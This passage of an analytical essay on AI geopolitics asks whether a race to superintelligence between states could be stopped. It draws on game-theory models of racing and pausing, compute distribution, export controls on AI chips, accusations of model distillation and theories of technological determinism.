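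With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. If enmity falls by half, the risk disappears for two teams and drops to 60% for five.

In this example, if every team knows how skilled the others are, the chance of disaster rises to about 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. This result casts doubt on the idea that openness will calm a race. But inspectors could check whether a country is building superintelligence without revealing how good its researchers are.

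The real race has two teams if we count only countries and many more if we count companies. A government can't do much about the number of foreign competitors, but it could merge its own companies' projects or make them follow the same rules. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would usually reduce the danger, though the model doesn't allow teams to opt out of racing.

### A leader and a laggard

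Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine many of these ideas in a model where one country can be ahead and either can pause. It has five variables:

- *Δ* is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard. At parity it is zero.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so with *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
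- *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, which both countries suffer. With *C* = 2, this would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.
- *σ* is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is small, the more capable country almost always wins.
- *s* is the chance that a racing country's superintelligence stays under control. A country that pauses has *s* = 1, and the paper assumes *s* = 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15% risk.

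If both countries do the same thing, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A country that races against a paused rival gets a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. If *P* is a country's chance of winning when both do the same thing, it pauses in response to a rival's pause if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

and pauses even though its rival races if

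*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Take two equal countries with *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1. *P* is then 0.5 and *B* is 1.5. The first threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59, and the second is (0.85/0.15) × 3.482 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. If *C* is below 1.59, both countries race. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in a trust game. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does. The table gives the same thresholds for other cases:

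| | Pauses if its rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pauses even if its rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, *W* = 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal countries, *W* = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Equal countries, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader, *Δ* = 0.2, *W* = 1 | −0.38 (always) | 1.35 |
| Laggard, *Δ* = 0.2, *W* = 1 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

Unless the table says otherwise, *σ* is 0.1.

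When *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86, the trust a country needs before it will pause varies widely. With *C* = 2, the formulas imply that a country will pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will, but with *C* = 5, it needs to be only about 20% sure. The trust needed can therefore fall a lot even if governments don't agree that superintelligence would be the worst thing imaginable.

In the case with a leader, one state can stop alone, contrary to the claim that none will. If *Δ* = 0.2 and *C* = 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins about 62% of the time, because its lead of 0.2 exceeds the 0.15 that the laggard gains by cutting corners. The leader prefers a 62% chance of a safe win to a better chance of winning with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard takes risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If *C* rises above 3.56, the laggard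 pauses as well, and neither country needs to trust the other. In this model, a race between equals is harder to stop than a race with a clear leader.

This differs from the RAND result because the two models assume different causes of danger. In the RAND model, any acceleration by either country imposes the full harm on both. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters, so a careful country that wins prevents the catastrophe. A leader has no reason to stop cutting corners on its own unless it could still finish first.

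That points to a limit of the model. A country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, just more safely, so a pause here is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. This partly explains why the threshold is as low as 1.59. If a pause meant that nobody built anything, as in the philosophy teacher's essay, a 15% risk would stop a country from building alone only if a catastrophe were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good.

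The model also has only two players, and more competitors would probably make a pause harder. Each player moves once, whereas real governments can watch each other and change their minds. A president facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term interest. The two governments might disagree about *C*, though Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is rising.

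The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. If the risk were 5%, the thresholds for equal countries would be about 2.93 and 5.16. Both countries would then race at some values of *C* where they could have trusted each other at 15%, but they would also pause unconditionally at lower values of *C*. Nobody knows how many months a gap of 0.2 represents, so we can't use the model to determine whether the present American lead of four to eight months is large enough for Washington to stop safely.

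Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But their formulas are easy to check, and they concede that the range in which countries would pause currently looks limited.

### What racing advocates assume

Much depends on *W*. When losing safely still leaves a country with 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for equal countries fall to 0.81 and 5.91. People who want their country to race usually think that *W* is close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this view:

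- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Another country is already racing or probably will.

AI has improved so quickly that it would be rash for a government to count on AGI being far off. People who doubt that AGI is feasible soon usually argue that nobody knows how difficult it is, and that returns on extra computing power may diminish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly accept, for the sake of argument, that it is feasible soon.

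Katzke and Futerman also accept that an enemy with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, but they argue that winning would be dangerous too. Americans who fear a Chinese superintelligence usually want to protect democracy, but a few Americans with unlimited power could also end it. And a country that controlled AGI first would not be safe if it still faced accidents, misuse and rebellion. Chinese dominance would still be unattractive to Americans, but these dangers narrow the difference between winning and losing, which lowers *W*.

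The assumption that someone else is racing is weaker, because China's government doesn't seem to be making superintelligence a priority. American behaviour could also affect whether it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that racing might be justified if a rival were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

Advocates of racing also argue that faster progress could make AI safer, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and may soon need them as research assistants. This argument has some merit, but if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Many safety tests are meant to tell developers when to stop, so they are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Some of the dangers, such as a rival starting a war to prevent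 its own defeat, also need political solutions, and AI can't speed up treaty negotiations the way it can speed up programming.

### Could a lead be decisive?

The case for a decisive strategic advantage rests on the possibility that AI will improve itself. If AI systems take over most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond humans. The leader could then use its better AI to defend and extend its lead. Amodei has also written that a temporary advantage could become a durable one.

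Katzke and Futerman argue that for this to work, the military leap would have to be extremely fast, or rivals would catch up or intervene. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since even a much stronger country wouldn't attack if it expected to lose a major city. These conditions are hard to meet because the leader would have to turn a research breakthrough into working weapons or cyberattacks that could disable hundreds of nuclear warheads, and trust them without a realistic test.

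*Against racing to AGI* adds that no single step in AI need be decisive. A country with a much better model might dominate one that is 15 generations behind, but not one that is a single generation behind. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, which factories take time to produce. A country that is losing could also resort to sabotage or steal its rival's model. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

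Mateusz points out that even a far more powerful country may not be able to impose its will on another. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still didn't get what it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have kept everyone else away. As Mateusz partly concedes, the island is a weak comparison, because outsiders have little to gain by conquering it and would have to kill many of its people. The wars are more relevant, since American leaders cared a great deal about the outcome. But a superintelligence might offer ways to get obedience without a long occupation, and nobody can rule that out from wars between humans.

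The disagreement is mainly about speed. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so an American lead could be decisive only if both AI improved enormously in those months and the United States could use the improvement before China caught up. I think the second condition is less likely, because chips, factories and armies change more slowly than software. That makes *W* = 1 hard to justify, but it isn't enough to estimate *W* reliably.

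*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that as AI improves, security officials could worry more and more about a rival gaining a decisive advantage, even if it remains deeply uncertain whether this is technically possible. Some might come to think that preventing it is worth risking nuclear war.

### A contest with no finish line

Some critics think it is a mistake to call AI competition a race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the space race had a clear end, when an astronaut planted a flag on the Moon, but that competition in AI has none. One country gets ahead for a while, and others copy it. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar one four months later. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rivals, threatening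 them into submission or destroying their ability to do AI research, and the two professors think politicians who want this should say so.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. A few countries and companies have kept their advantage in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. Ideas about AI spread much more easily, with the significant exception that advanced AI needs the chips those machines make. Self-improving AI might also let one country pull away, but Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that country down before its lead becomes permanent.

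Sam Roggeveen quotes a similar argument by Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang expects Chinese companies to follow closely if an American laboratory achieves superintelligence. He argues that the United States might then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage is decisive immediately. Roggeveen replies that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference during the Cold War. So the value of a lead depends partly on whether the countries are already at war.

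If the race has no finish line, governments have less reason to gamble on dangerous AI. A country that spends six months testing a model might lose six months of advantage, but it could catch up later. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, *W* is smaller and countries become willing to pause at a lower *C*.

Prasad and Welch call a contest without a finish line an indefinite race, in which each side has to keep trying to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there is no GDP race, yet every government wants its economy to grow. Arbel and Tokson expect that AI development "would not stall" if politicians stopped talking about a race, because companies would still compete. They think the companies would test their systems more carefully, if only to avoid being sued. Without a finish line, AI could therefore be safer and still progress steadily, with each country improving its models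 because the others are improving theirs.

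## If one country stopped, would progress continue?

If one country stopped developing frontier AI, others would almost certainly still make some progress, but how fast would depend on which country stopped. A Chinese halt would barely slow progress at the frontier, while an American halt would probably slow it a great deal, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and Chinese developers still learn from American models and rely partly on American-designed chips.

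### The arithmetic of stopping

A short calculation makes a race among five powers look very hard to stop. Suppose the United States, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Europe each have an 80% chance of stopping, and that no decision affects any other. All five stop with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one continues is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

With ten countries it would be 89%. Each country is very likely to stop, yet somebody probably carries on.

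But governments watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If the other four copied the United States, the chance that anyone continued would be only 20%. An agreement links decisions in the same way, because each government stops on condition that the others do. One country's decision to stop can also make others more likely to continue. They may find that chips are cheaper and that they have more to gain, which could tempt a government that would otherwise have stopped. In the extreme case, exactly one country always continues, and each has a 20% chance of being that country. So if each country has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that progress continues somewhere could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

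The calculation also counts progress as continuing if only Russia continues. A country that stopped would end progress if nobody else carried on, and would slow it if the others carried on much more slowly. In the example with independent decisions, there is a 67% chance that someone continues, a 36% chance that the United States or China does, and a 20% chance that the United States does. People who say that stopping is pointless usually have the 67% in mind, but the two smaller numbers matter more for the pace of progress.

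### How much compute would remain?

Customs records and production data show roughly where the world's AI chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in October 2026, estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the United States stopped, other countries would therefore still have 28% of the world's AI compute, more than a third of it in China, whereas about 90% would remain if China stopped.

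These shares can be turned into time. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the remaining compute grew at that rate, the rest of the world would get back to today's total after

9 × log₂(1/0.28) ≈ 17 months

without the United States, and after 9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 1.4 months without China. China alone would need about 26 months to have as much compute as the United States has now.

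The shares are only a rough guide to who could build frontier models, because they count chips by location rather than by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the US government ordered American companies to stop abroad as well as at home, less than 28% of the world's AI compute would remain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that most AI compute probably goes to other work, so a frontier developer could grow by taking over some of those chips. But few countries other than the United States and China have such developers. Those two account for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models in the Epoch AI database that Poleg charts.

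China has enough chips to support at least one very large developer, if it pooled them. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips with the same theoretical computing power. The world had 17.1 million of these, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so China's tenth would be about 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.2 million. China as a whole has more compute than Colossus 2, but dozens of companies share it.

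China would find it harder to keep expanding its stock of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would need about 12 years to make up the difference between the Chinese and American stocks if its output stayed at the 2026 level, or about four if its output doubled every year. Other Chinese chipmakers would help, but about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and that supply may not last.

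### What a follower learns from the leader

To carry on, a country needs chips, but it also needs to know how to build the models. This knowledge spreads in several ways. Developers publish papers, as DeepSeek did with its training methods. Anyone can download an open-weight model and build on it, as Yandex did with Qwen. Researchers take what they know to their next employer, and in *On Inevitability* (2026) the blogger Borretti describes them moving from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic and back. Knowledge can also spread through theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

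In 2026 the US government worried most about distillation, in which a developer sends a huge number of questions to a rival's stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can copy some of the stronger model's abilities this way without seeing its code or parameters, and for much less than the rival spent developing them.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies said the companies sent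 requests through several channels to get around American restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

China's government denied the accusation and defended the practice. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry also called the accusation groundless, but added that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. In July it had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. It now promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment.

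The two sides also disagree about the evidence. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the agencies provided none. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which model each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. These accusations are specific, but outsiders can't easily check them. American companies had made similar claims before. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cited a February OpenAI memo that accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models.

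It is much less clear how far distillation explains China's short lag behind the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A company could distil billions of tokens and still make most of its progress through its own researchers' work.

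The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless said on the day of the accusation, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he is right, China would be a poor replacement for the United States at the frontier, because it would have nobody left to copy. Yet Chen and Li also quote him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins". He may mean that China could win only if America stopped. But China would then have to learn to lead without copying, and Bessent gives no reason to think it would do so quickly.

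After an American halt, Chinese developers could probably still catch up and make some advances, because they would keep the papers, the downloaded models, the answers they had already collected from American models and their own trained staff. But they would have no newer models to distil and no rival to show them which approaches work. They would have to run the failed experiments themselves, and they lack the compute for that. American developers would lose much less from a Chinese halt. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models, which suggests that a halt would hurt them, but the leading American developers build their own models.

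### Who could halt everyone else?

A country that makes an essential part can stop other countries as well as itself. The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, stages where so few firms or states operate that they can hold up everyone else.

Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the circuits of advanced AI chips on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make almost every leading AI chip. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor supply data fast enough to keep it working. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about four-fifths of this memory, according to an online chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*. Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute.

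| Company | If it stopped | When others would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Chipmakers could not add much advanced capacity | Gradually, since installed machines keep running as long as they get parts and servicing |
| TSMC | Almost no new leading AI chips | Within months |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | Most new AI chips would have no suitable memory | Within months, once stockpiles ran out |
| Nvidia | Buyers would lose the most common AI chips | Soon, though Google, Amazon and AMD design alternatives |

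Nvidia is the easiest of these to replace, because other companies already design good AI chips, though TSMC makes most of those too. TSMC is probably the hardest to replace. It couldn't switch off chips that customers already have, so if it stopped production, the stock of compute would stop growing but wouldn't shrink. But if the stock doubles every nine months, about half of it at any time is less than nine months old, so developers who expect to train each model with much more compute than the last would quickly notice the halt.

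The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have no company at the frontier, yet any of them could do more to stop AI progress than Russia or Saudi Arabia. None seems likely to act alone, and Taiwan would be giving up its most important industry if it did. The United States has leverage over all three through its alliances and through American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose tools chip factories also need. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the American controls, says Washington dragged Japan and the Netherlands into them "unwillingly".

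China has less leverage. It restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals in 2025, which hurt carmakers and other manufacturers. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States.

The effect of an American halt would therefore depend on what happened to the chips. If American companies stopped building frontier models and Washington let Nvidia sell the chips they no longer needed to anyone, the halt might speed China up. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's, so Chinese companies could buy more compute in a single year than Huawei could make in many. If Washington kept its export controls, or persuaded its allies to cut production, China would be left mostly with the chips it had and those it could make. So the United States could slow the rest of the world substantially if it stopped selling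 chips as well as building models.

### What export controls allow

Export controls are one use of this power. The United States began its sweeping controls on China in October 2022 and has changed them repeatedly since. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

The United States loosened its rules on chip exports to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires officials to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, rather than presume denial, as they did before. Exporters have to show that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory has to test each shipment. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales to customers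 in the United States.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. American rules generally permitted them to use data centres outside China, as Epoch AI noted in its April report on smuggling. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule restricting chips for overseas data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is meant to make it harder for companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes to train advanced models in those data centres. It requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers.

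The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. It took effect on 19 November, and companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the new licences. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the H200 remains the best chip China may buy, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

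### Do the controls slow China down?

The clearest evidence that the controls slow China comes from memory and manufacturing. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and its transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's. Chinese memory makers produce much less HBM than Nvidia's suppliers do. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its share of Nvidia's output would be

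1 / (11 × 9) ≈ 1%.

If it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China could supply that year, it would still reach only about 11%.

According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia, which significantly delayed the model. DeepSeek does use Huawei chips to run the finished model. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan's claim is true, training on Chinese chips is possible but still hard enough that one of the country's best developers failed.

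Smuggling weakens the export controls but does not defeat them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The wide range of estimates makes it hard to judge how well the controls work, but even the highest is small compared with Nvidia's output for 2026.

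There is also good evidence that the controls have helped China's chip industry. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei became the leading source of AI compute in China after the H20 ban interrupted Nvidia's sales. The Cairo Review essay argues that Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China shows how hard it is to slow Chinese companies. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is also optimistic about Chinese memory, which it puts one product generation behind, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of two.

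These findings are compatible, because Huawei can win most of the Chinese market without foreign competition while China still has less compute than it would have had with Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures those chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at its 2026 rate. But H200 orders have been low, which suggests that Beijing's preference for domestic chips now also limits imports, and that some of the slowdown is therefore China's choice.

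Export controls will most likely slow Chinese AI until about 2030 and leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Huawei plans to release its first Ascend chip with stacked layers of circuits in 2030. Stacking could partly make up for Huawei's lack of ASML's best machines, but Nvidia expects to have stacked chips two years earlier, so it may not close the gap.

The controls also weaken American officials' argument that China would carry on if the United States stopped. The better the controls work, the less able China would be to continue at anything like the present pace.

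### Can such a concentrated industry be inevitable?

Borretti thinks this concentration is a reason to doubt that superintelligence is inevitable. He says the frontier in practice consists of two companies in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward, and they hire from the same small group of people, who use the same methods at about the same time. He points out that even North Korea built a nuclear weapon, whereas only the United States and China are in the AI race at all. He also suggests replacing "inevitable" with "inevitable within *n* years", because almost anything might happen eventually, and that tells us little about what people must do now.

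He overstates parts of this. Google is a serious competitor, with many of its researchers in London. He also says the leading companies have little political power to oppose regulation, which is hard to believe of an industry that helped raise over $100 million for a single political fund. Even with these corrections, the industry is still concentrated, though in a few companies rather than two.

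The best reply is that few developers are at the frontier because being first is expensive. Others reach the same level months later, often for much less money. Stanford HAI mentions OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly available model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. If the leading companies closed tomorrow, their researchers would look for new jobs, and investors would probably follow them. The small number of leaders would then understate how many developers could reach the frontier. To make a halt last, governments would have to stop the same people from starting again somewhere else.

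This reply is stronger over 30 years than over five. Chips will probably get cheaper and more people will learn how to train large models, so it would be unwise to rely on today's chokepoints for decades. But within five or ten years, a new group would need enormous amounts of compute, and almost all the best chips would still come from a few factories. Borretti is right that a few decisions could delay superintelligence considerably over that period. But those would have to be decisions to stop, and the US government is currently using its control over chips to slow China while American companies build as fast as they can.

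## Does competition between states make a technology unstoppable?

Competition between states makes it hard for any one of them to reject a powerful technology for long. But it doesn't make the technology unstoppable over a decade, and if the two leading states both held back, no other state would be strong enough to punish them. The general theories behind the race argument are mostly about what happens eventually, across many societies. They give fairly good support to the prediction that someone will build superintelligence one day, if it is possible, but much less to the prediction that AI will keep improving at today's pace.

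### Technological determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies adapt to it. Its best-known slogan is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate. The race argument depends only on the claim that technology follows its own course, which AI could do even if societies stayed free to decide how to use it.

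The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave the classic defence of this claim in *Do Machines Make History?*. He thought technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue", because each stage needs the knowledge and industrial skills of the one before. Hero of Alexandria had a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but some 1,700 years later James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop such technology, and he denied that anyone could use it to predict when discoveries would happen.

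Historians who study where particular technologies come from mostly disagree with the determinists. According to Smith, they generally find that technologies are social products, which democracies can control.

### How competition narrows the choice

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a way for both sides to be right. He called his mechanism military–economic adaptationism, and it works much like natural selection:

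1. Societies adopt different technologies, and organise themselves around them in different ways, for all sorts of reasons.
2. Some of these choices make a society richer or stronger in war.
3. Societies that reject those choices lose ground to rivals, who may conquer them, outgrow them or frighten them into copying.
4. In the long run, most surviving societies have made the choices that confer power, whether or not anyone wanted that outcome.

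The theory applies under certain conditions, of which Dafoe considers the scale of analysis the most prominent. Someone who studies one ministry for five years will see officials argue, compromise and choose. Those choices are real, but competition removes many of them over time, so someone who compares continents over five centuries will see that nearly every surviving state has firearms and a tax office.

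How much time this takes depends on how much power the technology confers. Suppose that a country which adopts a technology gains a fixed percentage every year on a country that refuses it. If *g* is that yearly gain, the adopter's relative strength after *t* years has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*t*:

| Yearly gain on the country that refuses | Growth in relative strength after ten years | Time to double relative strength |
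|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times | 70 years |
| 3% | 1.3 times | 23 years |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7 years |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 2.6 years |

If refusing a technology made a country lose 1% of its relative strength a year, it could refuse for a decade, lose about a tenth of that strength and then change its mind. A decade of refusal would be ruinous if the loss were 30% a year. Neither electricity nor computers gave any country a 30% annual advantage. People who expect AI to take over AI research think AI might, while people who expect companies to adopt AI slowly would put the figure nearer 1%. So a decade is long enough for Dafoe's mechanism to work only if AI turns out to be far more powerful than earlier technologies, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

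The number of states matters too. Selection works best with many competitors, because one of them is likely to adopt whatever confers power, and the rest then have to follow. With two leaders, a country that refuses alone still falls behind. But if the United States and China both refused to build superintelligence, neither would lose ground to the other, and no third country would have the chips to overtake them for some years. Dafoe's mechanism therefore supports the claim that no state can refuse alone for long, but not the claim that states can't refuse together, at least when so few states matter.

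The argument fits companies better than states. There are more companies, and one that falls behind can go bankrupt in a few years, whereas a weak state can survive for generations. But a government can change the rules for all the companies in its territory at once.

Governments also try to guess which technologies will confer power and adopt them early, rather than waiting for selection to act. This makes the mechanism much faster but less reliable, because a government that overestimates AI will race just as hard as one that judges it correctly.

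Competition rewards technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them, and a superintelligence that its builders couldn't control wouldn't make their country stronger, however capable it was. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect armies and factories to keep adopting AI that works, but a weaker reason to expect governments to keep pushing towards systems they might not control. Governments could still do so by mistake, and selection corrects mistakes only after they happen.

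### Simultaneous invention

Dafoe's mechanism explains how a technology spreads, but somebody has to invent it first. To show that somebody will, determinists usually cite simultaneous invention, in which several people independently come up with the same thing at about the same time. Four astronomers in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, soon after the telescope appeared, according to *Simultaneous Invention*. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 by 1961, according to an article quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton noticed that people had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early 19th century. Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several such lists into 1,546 cases, and concluded that inventors are more or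 less interchangeable.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make the boldest recent use of this evidence. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and way whatever anyone now chooses, and that these will include AI agents that replace human workers entirely.

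Their examples are good. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI, inferring from Nvidia's revenue that the compute needed to train GPT-4 existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained the model just two years later.

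Lists of famous cases don't show how common simultaneous invention is, though. (Roughly) Daily's article cites tentative estimates by the economist Matt Clancy that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. If that chance stayed the same, only about 22% of inventions would have a second inventor after 30 years, and it would take 83 years to reach half. These numbers are probably too low for a technology that nobody has invented yet, because people have little reason to reinvent what they can already buy. They are also averages. In Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*|

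, independent discovery turns out to be relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and AI is plainly one of those.

Chance alone can also produce a great many simultaneous inventions. Suppose that, in a given period, an average of *m* people would independently hit on each possible invention. If they do so at random, the chance that nobody finds a particular one is

e^(−*m*).

If an average of one person finds each possible invention (*m* = 1), two or more people find 26% of the inventions, one person finds 37%, and nobody finds the other 37%. Many inventions can therefore be found simultaneously while many others are missed, and the missed ones never appear on anyone's list.

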